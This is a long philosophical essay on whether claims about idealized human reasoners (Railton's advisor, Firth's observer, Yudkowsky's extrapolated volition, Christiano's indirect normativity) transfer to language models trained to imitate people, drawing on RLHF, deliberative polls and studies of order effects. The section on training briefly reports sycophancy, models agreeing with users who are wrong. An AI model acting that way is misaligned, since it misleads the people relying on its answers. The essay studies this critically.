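# Whether intuitions about idealized human reasoners hold for AI models trained to approximate them

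## Idealized reasoners, trained models and the step from one to the other

An idealized reasoner is a hypothetical human with advantages no real person has, such as full information, unlimited time or freedom from error. Philosophers use idealized reasoners to explain what makes something good for a person, or morally right. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, use them to describe a goal that nobody can write down directly, by saying that the system should aim at whatever people would choose after enough thought. Both groups have intuitions about how these reasoners would behave. For instance, it seems obvious that a better-informed person would drop certain mistakes, and plausible that a decent person would stay decent through centuries of reflection.

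Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from a vast amount of human writing, can answer almost any question in the manner of almost any person. Some researchers therefore propose using them as stand-ins for the imagined human. A learned approximation is a model trained on human behavior and used to produce what an actual or idealized human would say. Some intuitions about the imagined human may hold for the model and others may not.

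### The idealized reasoners

People often idealize one another in small ways. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A does what Fred asked but doesn't help him, because Fred would drop the request if he knew where the diamond was. People would say that Fred wants box B. They are imagining a Fred who knows where the diamond is, but he is so similar to the real Fred that hardly anyone notices the difference.

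Theories of ethics take the same approach much further. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine each one vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal human. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes Firth's admission that any plausible account of such an observer will be "a partial description of God". Firth leaves out ethical knowledge because defining the observer as someone who gets ethical questions right would make the theory circular.

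Peter Railton gives each person their own ideal advisor, an informed version of themselves. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) builds up to this theory in steps, starting from the view that something is good for me just in case I desire it. That view absurdly implies that a drug is good for me if I want it without knowing its long-term harm, so the theory adds full information about the drug. Information is useless to someone who cannot understand it, so the theory also adds the capacity to understand, acquaintance with the other lives open to me, and competence at fitting means to ends. With these additions, my informed self may be very different from me. If I am a laborer without schooling and my informed self has learned to love difficult theorems, his wish to prove one is little evidence of what is good for me.

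Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, therefore asks instead what a fully informed, fully rational version of a person, A+, would want the actual person, A, to want if A+ were in A's situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Philosophers still dispute the account, including Zhuang in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

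Reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named in 1971, is an idealized process of thinking for ordinary thinkers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person working back and forth between considered judgments about particular cases and the principles that seem to govern them. When a principle and a judgment clash, the person revises one or the other, and equilibrium is the state in which they all fit together. The process needs some judgments to start from, and the entry discusses which ones to admit. Someone who admits only a few well-considered judgments may reach a quite different equilibrium from someone who admits every hunch.

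Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole. Coherent extrapolated volition, his proposed goal for a very powerful AI, is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish to be, and had grown up farther together. It counts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Yudkowsky included growing up together because he did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by deciding everything "alone in a padded cell". *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, lists three directions in which to extrapolate an individual: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge together with some self-control.

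None of this specifies what an engineer should compute. Christiano (2012) tried to specify it in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that yields the right goal instead of the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* summarizes the idea by defining the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good I would judge w to be after idealized reflection. In Christiano's version, an emulation of one actual human brain does the reflecting, in a hypothetical environment with unlimited computing power. The emulated person can build companions, run experiments and think for as long as she likes before she settles on an output, which the AI then tries to satisfy. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, participants point out that the AI never has to run this vast computation and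 only has to reason about what the result would probably be. Christiano considered the proposal the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", but not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. His later construction, HCH, replaces the emulated person with a hypothetical human who can put subquestions to perfect imitations of herself, each of whom can do the same.

Yudkowsky roughly ranks these reasoners by their distance from the real person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, their present self would find the wish incomprehensible. The diamond is a short-distance case. For a long-distance case, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks how Fred would write the code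 of a safe one. Fred would need years of learning, new skills and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs. Yudkowsky calls this variation "spread". The theories deal with cases like the code, although most of people's confidence about idealized reasoners comes from cases like the diamond.

### How a language model comes to imitate people

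Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining. The developers collect a huge body of text, cut it into tokens (words and pieces of words), and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the average of

−log p(next token | preceding tokens),

a quantity that is small when the model gave high probability to the token that really came next. To do well at this the model has to pick up a good deal about people. An angry letter to a newspaper continues differently from a sermon, and a nurse's account of a night shift differently from a patient's. So pretraining yields a model of what a great many people write, in whatever circumstances they wrote it, which usually means in some hurry and with part of the facts.

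After pretraining, the developers turn this general predictor into an assistant. They typically train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and the developers fit a second model that gives each answer a score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is modeled as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Many developers also train on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming, where the reward depends on whether the solution works.

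Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that raters' comparisons amount to choosing whichever response "feels right given the rater's priors", which can differ from the rater's own considered preference for accuracy. Raters without expertise fall back on fluency, confidence and length as signs of quality, and they reward agreement more reliably than correction. Kazeev and Phan link this to sycophancy, the tendency of trained models to agree with users who are wrong. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments, but its contrast between raters' choices and their considered preferences is relevant here. The idealized reasoner is a person without haste or misinformation, and a rater's quick comparison may be affected by both.

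The user takes the last step by writing a persona, a description of a person placed in the model's prompt (the text to which the model responds). The persona might be a 52-year-old electrician from Leeds who left school at sixteen and votes irregularly, and the model then answers as that person. A user can also describe someone impossible, such as an electrician who has read every book on tax policy and thought about it for a century. The model will answer that prompt too, although its training data contains no examples of such a person, only many examples of how writers portray wise people.

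That gap exists at every stage. No developer trains a model on the answers of idealized humans, because no records of such answers exist. Existing records do include people's guesses about what they would think if they knew more, and some cases of people changing their minds after learning something, but both come from ordinary people.

### The transfer inference

The step from the imagined human to the actual program has a simple form:

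1. The idealized human has property F.
2. The model approximates that human.
3. Therefore the model has property F.

This report uses *transfer* for the step from idealized reasoners to trained models. People seldom write this step out, but they rely on it whenever they cite a thought experiment about reflective humans as a reason to trust a machine. *Normative extrapolated volition*, an entry on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, comes close to stating it. According to the entry, a person can get true information about what is right from a sufficiently intelligent AI that approximately extrapolates the person's volition using a good model of their mind. In its example, if a trustworthy AI of this kind reports that after more thought you would not want to eat cows, you have learned something about whether eating cows is right. The example assumes that the AI is intelligent and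 trustworthy and that its model of the mind is good. Someone would have to establish each of these for a real system.

As it stands, the argument is invalid because "approximates" does not specify how the model resembles the human. A wax apple approximates an apple in color and shape, but it does not rot or provide nourishment. We can infer that the model has F only if it resembles the human closely enough in the respects on which F depends, and does so under the conditions in which F is supposed to appear.

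Let h be an actual person, m a model of her, and I an idealizing operation, such as supplying all the relevant facts or allowing a year of reflection. Evidence about the model usually has the form m ≈ h, meaning that the two give similar answers to ordinary questions. The conclusion people want is I(m) ≈ I(h), for example that after a long period of reflection the model would end up near where she would. This follows only if I changes the model in roughly the way it changes the person, and doesn't magnify the small initial differences between them. Someone could also skip the operation and ask the model directly for its best estimate of I(h), but then the idealizing happens inside a single prediction, and there is no record of I(h) to check it against. An exact copy of the person would remove most of these worries, but trained models are inexact copies, and how much the inexactness matters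 depends on I.

A crude approximation of a person can work well enough in everyday life, which makes the inference look safer than it is. The Alignment Forum entry describes a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, consult your idea of your friend, and bring the lemonade. Your idea is good enough here because the extrapolation is small, you have seen your friend make similar choices, and your friend will complain at once if you are wrong. Without those conditions, the crudeness of the approximation starts to matter. The post *coherent extrapolated dreaming* uses a thought experiment about an imitator of somebody's Twitter posts to ask what kind of model captures the part of a person that extrapolation should amplify. A program might match a woman's posts word for word and still lack the part of her that would have grown wiser over another thirty years.

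### Four kinds of claim

F can be many kinds of thing, and the evidence that would support a transfer depends on the kind.

An endpoint claim is about what the reasoner would finally conclude, such as "After considering every argument, you would not want to eat cows." Nobody can observe a human's endpoint, so nobody can compare a model's endpoint with it.

A direction claim is about which way information or argument would move the reasoner's view, for example that Lonnie would want milk less if he learned what it does to a dehydrated stomach. Direction claims are far more modest than endpoint claims, and researchers can test them by telling people something and asking them again. Railton thought that direction claims might even add up to endpoint claims. He observed that people have fairly definite ideas about how one new belief would change someone's desires, and that a very large change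 in belief can consist of many small ones. A chain of small steps might therefore lead from A to A+, provided that the order of learning makes no difference in the end, which Railton conceded was "a big 'if'".

A competence claim holds that the reasoner would tend to reach true answers. Christiano's proposal needs one, since an emulated person with unlimited time is of little use if she cannot solve the problem. A participant in the online discussion argued that a village fool would presumably fail, so there must be some threshold of intelligence, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent human is above it. Researchers can partly test the competence of both people and models with questions whose answers are known, but idealizers most want to settle questions whose answers nobody knows.

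A character claim holds that the reasoner would stay honest, careful or benevolent throughout. Another participant challenged this part of the proposal, arguing that a man locked in a box for the rest of his life to settle an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer, may be mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making the place extremely pleasant and creating a community to work with. That answers the complaint about loneliness, but it does less to address another worry from the same discussion, that the person would have to keep her own values, and those of everyone she created, from drifting over the whole period. Competence would not guarantee good character either, since a highly capable person can still act out of spite.

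### Three uses of a model's answer

Suppose a model prompted with a persona answers that a certain tax is unfair. Whether that answer is a mistake depends on its purpose.

A persona's answer can be used to predict what people think or as evidence of what is true. A pollster who wants to know what electricians in Leeds think of the tax needs an answer that matches their views, however confused they are about it. If Lonnie asks a model whether to drink the milk, he needs an answer that is right about dehydration, whether or not other thirsty travelers would agree with it. A persona that faithfully reproduces popular errors, as the pollster wants, is therefore dangerous for him.

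The remaining use treats the reasoner's answer as the standard, so an act is right, or a thing good, because the reasoner approves of it. Ben-Moshe separates theories on which the responses of suitably placed people constitute what is right from theories on which those responses are evidence of it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, draws the same distinction for well-being, between desires that ground what is good for a person and desires that merely track it. Sobel is replying to David Enoch, who compared idealizing desires to improving a watch. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect, and nobody would have that reason to improve the watch. Enoch concluded that philosophers who idealize a person's desires implicitly assume a truth for those desires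 to track.

Sobel replies that information has another purpose, to show the person what an option would really be like. Careful tasters who want to know which ice cream they like best can rinse their mouths between flavors and vary the order without any view about which flavor ought to win. This seems right about tasters, but it is less help to someone who would treat a model's answer as the standard, because rinsing the mouth improves a test of the taster's own palate. My informed preference may be the standard, but a model's answer about what I would want if I knew more is only evidence of that preference, and it can be wrong.

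On Railton's account, certain facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and those facts explain why Lonnie-Plus, his perfect advisor, would recommend them. Railton compares a physicist with ideal information who assigns a probability of one fifth to a radioactive decay event. The laws of physics make the probability one fifth, and they explain the physicist's judgment. In a case like Lonnie's, then, a model that approximates the advisor can be wrong about what is good for him either because it misreports the advisor or because the advisor is less than perfect and misjudges the facts.

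### Deliberative polls and two kinds of fidelity

Researchers can't produce Lonnie-Plus, but they can give real people somewhat better information and see how their views change. The most systematic method is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s. The organizers first survey a random sample of a population on an issue. The participants then read briefing materials that set out the main positions fairly. Often over a weekend, they discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards they take the same survey again. Many organizers also survey a comparison group that did not deliberate, to separate the effect of the event from the effect of the news at the time.

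Participants in a deliberative poll are still far from fully informed after a weekend, and they bring their ordinary tempers and loyalties. The poll therefore provides no direct evidence of where idealized reasoning would end up. But it does provide a rare record of the same people's views before and after learning and discussion, which makes it the natural check on claims about the direction in which a model's views move.

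Static fidelity is how closely a model's answers match those that people give at one moment. Dynamic fidelity is how closely changes in a model's answers match the changes that people show after the same information or discussion. Suppose that 40 percent of a panel supports a carbon tax before deliberating and 55 percent afterwards. Among a set of personas built to resemble the panel, support is 41 percent at first and 42 percent after the same briefing and a simulated discussion. The personas' initial static fidelity is excellent, but their dynamic fidelity is poor because their support rose by one point instead of fifteen. If their support had risen from 30 to 45 percent, their static fidelity would have been poor and their dynamic fidelity, at least for the panel as a whole, perfect.

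Most ways of idealizing reasoners involve changing their situation, by giving them more facts, arguments or time. A model's close match with people's views at one moment is therefore weak support for using it to predict the views of a better-informed public. Even when the model matches the totals, it can be wrong about how individuals changed their views, since a panel can shift by fifteen points because a few people changed sides or because many did and most of the changes canceled out.

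## How reliable the thought experiments are about humans

The transfer inference starts from the premise that an idealized human would have some property F. If the premise is false, the inference gives no reason to expect F in an AI, even one that models a person perfectly. Nobody has observed an idealized human, so most of the support for such premises comes from imagining one. Since the late 1980s, a number of philosophers have doubted that anyone can imagine such a person in the detail the theories require. More recently, experimenters have tested some of the more modest assumptions behind these thought experiments, including that people judge differently after reflection.

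### Incompatible lives

Full-information theories, such as Railton's, rely on an advisor who knows everything relevant about the lives open to a person, including what it would be like to live them. David Sobel (1994), Connie Rosati (1995) and Don Loeb (1995) argued against such theories, largely because they doubted that one person could know all this.

Sobel uses first kisses to illustrate the difficulty. Someone might have her first kiss with any of several people, and full information would include how each of these first kisses would feel. After one of them, she can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone, so further kisses would not teach her how the other first kisses would have felt.

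Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) extends the problem to character. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the article, contrasts her cases with a choice between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating the licorice leaves a person's tastes much as they were. But someone who chooses between living attentively toward other people and staying stubbornly blind to their feelings is also choosing which of her sensibilities will develop and which will fade. To appreciate both lives from the inside, an advisor would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled personality from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that this advisor is hard to imagine but does not prove that she is impossible. That seems fair, since the argument relies on what normal people can appreciate, and the advisor is by definition not normal.

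*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) considers how an idealizer might have one person live all the lives in turn. If she remembers the earlier lives, those memories will affect how she experiences the later ones, and the problem of the first kiss returns. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end, she experiences each life genuinely but compares them from an outlook she had in none of them. A woman who was content for forty years as a nun might no longer understand that contentment once she also remembers several decades of gambling. The sudden return of so many memories might also drive her mad. A theorist can stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the original person to speak for her would.

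*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, presents Sobel's objections for readers interested in AI. Two of the objections concern the advice itself. A person's outlook changes over her life, so her informed self at thirty may disagree with her informed self at seventy, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them. The informed self may also conclude that the actual self would be better off dead. Having experienced perfection, she could see an ordinary life as we might see our own after an accident that caused severe mental damage. She would then be judging that life by how far it falls short of perfection, when she should judge it by how good it is.

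Loeb's objections in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) are more practical. A person would need many lifetimes to learn enough, and their judgments would keep changing as they learned more. If a theorist included only the information available to the science of the day, a medieval patient's good would depend on medieval medicine, which might well have recommended bleeding her.

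Even a choice between two lives can be hard to resolve. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone considering marriage who knows she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. She already has the relevant information, and more would not tell her which future self's preferences to satisfy.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 defend Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. They argue that a philosopher who defines a person's good needs a correct answer in every case, whereas an AI estimating it can tolerate some error. They suggest a parliament, adapted from an idea of Nick Bostrom's. The AI would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and some of these versions would vote and trade with one another over what to recommend. Each member would live only one life, so none would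 need amnesia. They admit that no member could compare her own life with all the others, that a random selection of members might produce "a vote by the mad" if most paths lead to insanity, and that the parliament might still judge the actual person better off dead.

Yudkowsky, commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, traces the worry that an advisor would see the actual person's life as a terrible loss to the way people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. Experimenters can exploit this in laboratories to make people's preferences circular. Any consistent extrapolation would therefore have to remove it, and the advisor would then no longer see the person's life that way. He also questions whether living a life is the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he does not want this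 to count as a reason to give it to him.

Heroin is an easy case because nearly everyone agrees about it now. In harder cases, somebody has to decide which experiences inform a person and which only change what she wants, and Yudkowsky does not claim to have a full method for deciding.

Defenders can also make a weaker claim. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't refute the view that a person's good is what she would want if she knew all that she is *capable* of knowing. And a commenter on Muehlhauser's article remarked that a theory should be no more precise than its subject, so a theory of heaps of sand should be vague about how many grains make a heap. Perhaps some pairs of lives likewise have no ranking. Both replies seem reasonable to me, but they give up the single, complete verdict that many people have in mind when they talk about what someone would ultimately want. Lonnie,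 the dehydrated traveler who craves milk, is in a much better position, because he is missing one fact about his stomach and can learn it without living anybody else's life.

### Why informed desires should count for more

David Enoch raised a different problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He thinks that if desires make things good for people, actual desires are the natural ones to use. But using them has absurd results, since people want things that harm them. Informed desires give better results, but a theorist who chooses them for that reason seems to be adjusting the theory to fit answers she had already accepted on other grounds.

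One reply Enoch considers is that people already idealize in daily life. Someone unsure about a job, for example, tries to picture a week in the office and trusts her reaction more as a result. Enoch answers that she does this because she thinks the job's value is independent of her reaction and that a vivid picture helps her detect it. He makes an exception for theorists who openly say they are revising the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel observes that many prominent defenders of informed-desire theories presented them as such revisions.

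Sobel's own reply, which he illustrated with the careful ice cream tasters, starts from the object of a desire. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. In a sense, she wants only the marriage she imagines, not the one she would have. More information would make her desire respond to the marriage as it would really be. Sobel borrows a phrase from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick to say that idealizing is meant to give a "perfect forecast" of each option, emotional as well as intellectual.

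Sobel also accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot provide the forecast, which makes the first-kiss example relevant again. If nobody can have a perfect forecast of every life, his answer to Enoch justifies idealizing only as far as forecasts can go. That is far enough to call off the wedding, but perhaps not far enough to rank ten thousand possible lives. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again questioning theorists who privilege some of our responses over others. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, grants that these theories face significant conceptual and practical challenges but considers the informed versions more plausible than their critics maintain.

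### Insight and manipulation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has treated a view of this type as his best guess about ethics, thinks much of its appeal comes from a special kind of case. In his example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot without consciousness, and Alfred would stop caring about it in this way if he knew. The information would correct a mistake about the means to something Alfred already wants.

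In most of Carlsmith's other cases, the person isn't missing a fact in the way Alfred is. Denny knows he could save several lives in expectation by donating $10,000, but is inclined to buy a grand piano. He would donate if he imagined the lives vividly. Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Many people will say that the real Denny is the one who imagines vividly and the real Harriet is the one who disowns her cruelty. That requires deciding that vividness is an improvement and not a distortion, and that a desire about one's desires outranks the desires themselves.

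Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has the instruction to maximize paperclips written in one place in its program. An engineer could make this robot vastly more knowledgeable and then check that the instruction hadn't changed. Carlsmith assumes that human values are tangled up with habits, beliefs and ways of thinking, rather than stored in one place. If so, no one could hold a person's values fixed while improving everything else, and there would be no independent way to tell whether an improved person had discovered what she valued or had come to value something else.

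Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy to show how strange the result of idealization might be. This being shows him its favorite world, which is full of complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. It can't explain the appeal in terms he would understand, except to say that the world is "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or a world of happy puppies, and the being tells him gravely that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, he would agree if he were enlarged in the same way. He can't tell whether the being sees something precious that he can't or has become an alien.

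A more ordinary case is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and that she would afterwards regard the book as a revelation. To her now, it looks like brainwashing. Carlsmith considers a test for separating legitimate persuasion from manipulation, which is whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. A pattern of flashing pixels that could convince someone of anything correctly fails this test. Growing up in a town also fails to a degree, since people come to love whichever town they grew up in, yet few of us think of that love as manipulation. The egoist novel passes because its effect depends on its content.

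Carlsmith doubts that letting the person choose her own method of idealization would avoid the problem. Her present preferences about methods may conflict, or may be mistaken in the way that idealizing was meant to correct. Her *idealized* preferences are no better a guide, because almost any process can produce a person who approves of it. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips, for example, will probably approve of the brainwashing. Adding checks, such as having ten copies of the person think about each step for a thousand years, doesn't help much either, because one could still ask why there were not a hundred copies.

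None of this shows that every set of values is a possible result of idealization. Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, and that even if they don't, a person's possible selves might agree about a lot. Few of them would end up devoted to producing helium or eating bricks. Rough claims like this about where idealization would lead are easier to believe than claims about whether someone would become an egoist or prefer the mirrors to the puppies.

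### Choosing one's own experiences

If some experiences damage a person's judgment, someone imagining an idealized version of her can let her choose which experiences to have and when. The journalist Christopher Hitchens had defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique, but he accepted an offer to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. Presumably he already knew that it was very unpleasant. In an online exchange about AI safety, one participant used his case to argue that real people in a situation often deserve more trust than idealized people who reason about it from somewhere safe and familiar. Another replied that an idealized person who thinks an experience would improve her views can choose to have it and can wait until she is ready, while real people often have no say in what happens to them or when. The first participant accepted this reply.

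Letting the idealized person control her experiences is a good reply to the charge that she would be sheltered and ignorant. It also makes her situation more comfortable than the one in which most of us form our views. But she has to decide which experiences are worth having before she has had them, using her unimproved judgment. An altruist who reads the egoist novel stops being an altruist, so her choice about whether to read it determines whether she remains one. As the first participant noted, an idealized person might also decline to be waterboarded because it is horrible, even though the experience matters for deciding how to treat people who have no such choice. Control over her experiences therefore protects her from some kinds of damage, but where she ends up still depends on where she starts and the order in which she learns things.

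### What reflection does to real people's judgments

Experimenters cannot give anyone a century to think, but they can test whether a little more thought changes people's answers. Some philosophers claimed that it must, after surveys found that people's judgments about famous philosophical cases varied in odd ways. They objected that quick answers to a questionnaire don't matter, and that only careful reflection reveals what people really think about knowledge or moral responsibility.

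Kneer, Colaço, Alexander and colleagues (2021) tested this objection in *On Second Thought*, with five studies and more than 1,800 participants. Some participants judged the cases under the usual survey conditions. The researchers encouraged others to think harder, for example with a compulsory delay, a financial incentive or a request for reasons. The two groups gave essentially the same judgments.

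This result has at least two possible explanations. The quick answers may already have expressed settled views, in which case they are a fair guide to what the same people would say after more thought. Or a few extra minutes may be too weak a treatment to show anything about the effect of years of thought. Either way, the result undermines the assumption that a person who pauses and tries hard will see a case differently from one who doesn't. Deliberative polls add information and discussion with other people to the extra time, so their results are about a different treatment.

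Other experiments bear on Railton's proviso that the order of learning must make no difference in the end. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested something close to it on more than 300 professional philosophers, who might be expected to have thought most of the relevant thoughts already. They also recruited academics from other fields and people outside universities. Everyone judged pairs of moral scenarios, and the researchers varied which came first. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it toward one other person in one scenario, and by pushing someone into its path in the other.

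The order of the cases affected people's judgments, and it affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. The philosophers also said how much they agreed with general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Their answers depended substantially on the order in which they had seen the cases. This is a difficulty for reflective equilibrium, because philosophers with the same education who consider the same cases could arrive at different principles, each fitting the judgments its holder happened to make first.

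Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects on the trolley problem again in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They added a well-known problem about a disease, which describes the same outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost, and the wording affected philosophers too. This time they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This did not shrink the effects, and they were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

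Later work is slightly more favorable to experts. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), tested five well-known biases on ethicists and laypeople. Some of the biases also affected the ethicists, but in some cases they had a slight advantage over the laypeople. Joanna Demaree-Cotton, in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), cautions against reading too much into such effects, because a statistically significant difference between groups can leave most individual judgments unchanged. Suppose 70 percent of people approve of an action when they see one case first, and 55 percent when they see the other first. If every change goes in the same direction, the order changes the answer for only 15 people in 100.

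I think the experiments count against the casual form of the competence claim, which is that more reflection reliably brings a thoughtful person nearer the truth. They count much less against the claim about an idealized reasoner with unlimited time, who could go through the cases in every order, notice that her answers differed, and ask why. Each participant saw only one order, so none of them could notice this inconsistency in their own answers. But the experiments don't show what the idealized reasoner would conclude after noticing it, and the philosophers who had spent careers on these puzzles were not visibly closer to finding out.

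### What would make a verdict binding

Rosati thinks that a person's good must connect with something she cares about, and that a full-information theory can fail to provide the connection. If a person receives a reliable report that her idealized self would want her to give up her career, she can still ask why she should care. Norlin's review gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealized self must have empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. If she lacks empathy, her idealized self's wishes may move her no more than the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate would move someone who hates chocolate.

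Noggle (1996), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes a similar intuition, that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for the stronger requirement and concludes that none succeeds. A related complaint is that these theories identify a person with her current motivations and so leave no room for her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) answers it in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by treating those ideals as part of her motivations. Sobel observes that visitors to a town happily ask residents with similar tastes where to eat, although the visitors don't yet have the desires they will form after hearing the answer.

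In the restaurant case, however, the visitor differs little from her idealized self, and she will soon find out whether she likes the food. When the idealized self is very different from the actual person, continuity is an obvious requirement. She might be more willing to listen if she could reach that self through many small changes, each of which made sense to her at the time. Yet people can also be corrupted gradually, with every step seeming sensible. Her endorsement of the procedure also helps, if she gives it in advance and with some idea of where the procedure leads. Endorsement after the fact adds little, for the reason Carlsmith gave about brainwashing.

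According to Shemmer, Rosati does not require the idealized self to be the same person in the ordinary sense. It can have authority if its standpoint addresses the concerns that led the actual person to look for a better view. Shemmer adds that the advice must be justifiable to the actual person, at least in principle, which seems to me a more useful condition than either continuity or endorsement. She may not be able to follow the justification, but someone she has good reason to trust should be able to. His example is a fully informed self who converts to a religion when the available information permits but does not require it. The converted self would like the actual person to convert too, but if the information gives her no reason to, it is unreasonable for her to do so merely because her informed self has.

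In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose an AI system that would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's ideal observer, but would apply the user's own principles and values. A user who cares about animal suffering and poverty might ask it which charity to support. It would gather more information than she could and apply her criteria without fatigue or favoritism. It could also point out conflicts between her principles, helping her toward reflective equilibrium. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such help would enhance her autonomy.

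Their argument is good for cases like Alfred's or Lonnie's, where the user endorses the criteria and the system supplies facts and consistency. But when her principles conflict, consistency alone doesn't determine which should give way, and the order in which the advisor presents the cases could influence her choice, as it influenced the philosophers'.

Benjamin Lang's proposal for personalized AI advisors puts more emphasis on continuity. Such an advisor would reason with one user, learn only from her once paired, and take account of how she hopes to change. In a commentary, Matthieu Queloz worried about unequal power between advisor and user. When they disagree about what she really values, the advisor can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today's view is an outlier. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI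 Advisors*, Lang (2025) agrees that such evidence would be hard to resist and thinks it should be, because the user ought to take it seriously if thirty close friends and relatives produced it or if she found the same pattern in her own journals.

This is right about evidence of what she has valued so far. But if she has just learned something important, she will also look like an outlier beside the 132 occasions on which she didn't know it. The advisor needs a theory of how values change to tell growth from a lapse, and Lang acknowledges that this theory must come from outside the user. He compares such built-in commitments to the assumptions that any intelligible conversation requires, and suggests that developers may need to disclose them. But an assumption about which changes in a person count as growth can do more harm than one about logic, because it determines whether the advisor treats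 the reader of the egoist novel as enlightened or as damaged, which is the question the user would most want the advisor to answer.

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) looks for authority in impartiality rather than in continuity with one person. Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. People cannot do this on request, since a wealthy person who imagines not knowing her wealth still has a lifetime's experience of it. A language model has no such biography, and its training includes the arguments of both rich and poor people. Neuman suggests that it might therefore approach a "view from everywhere".

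Neuman cautions that a model's even-handed answers would not prove that it reasons impartially, since they might instead average the opinions in its training data or repeat the restrained institutional tone that developers reward. Even impartial reasoning would not settle which principles to choose. Neuman notes that the economist John Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but Harsanyi derived utilitarianism, while Rawls derived principles that give priority to the worst off. They made different assumptions about how such people should handle risk, and a model would have to make some assumption too.

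Of the possible sources of authority, a model could most plausibly satisfy Shemmer's condition today, because it can give reasons that other people can examine. If a model predicts that milk will make Lonnie worse, he or a doctor can check the physiology. He should then drink something else because of what he has learned about his stomach, and it matters little whether the model has accurately predicted what Lonnie-Plus would say. If a model predicted that his fully enlarged self would prefer the mirrors to the puppies but could not explain why, Lonnie would have to trust it in the way people normally trust only advisors with a record of being right, and nobody has been able to keep such a record on questions of this kind.

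## When an approximation shares the properties of what it approximates

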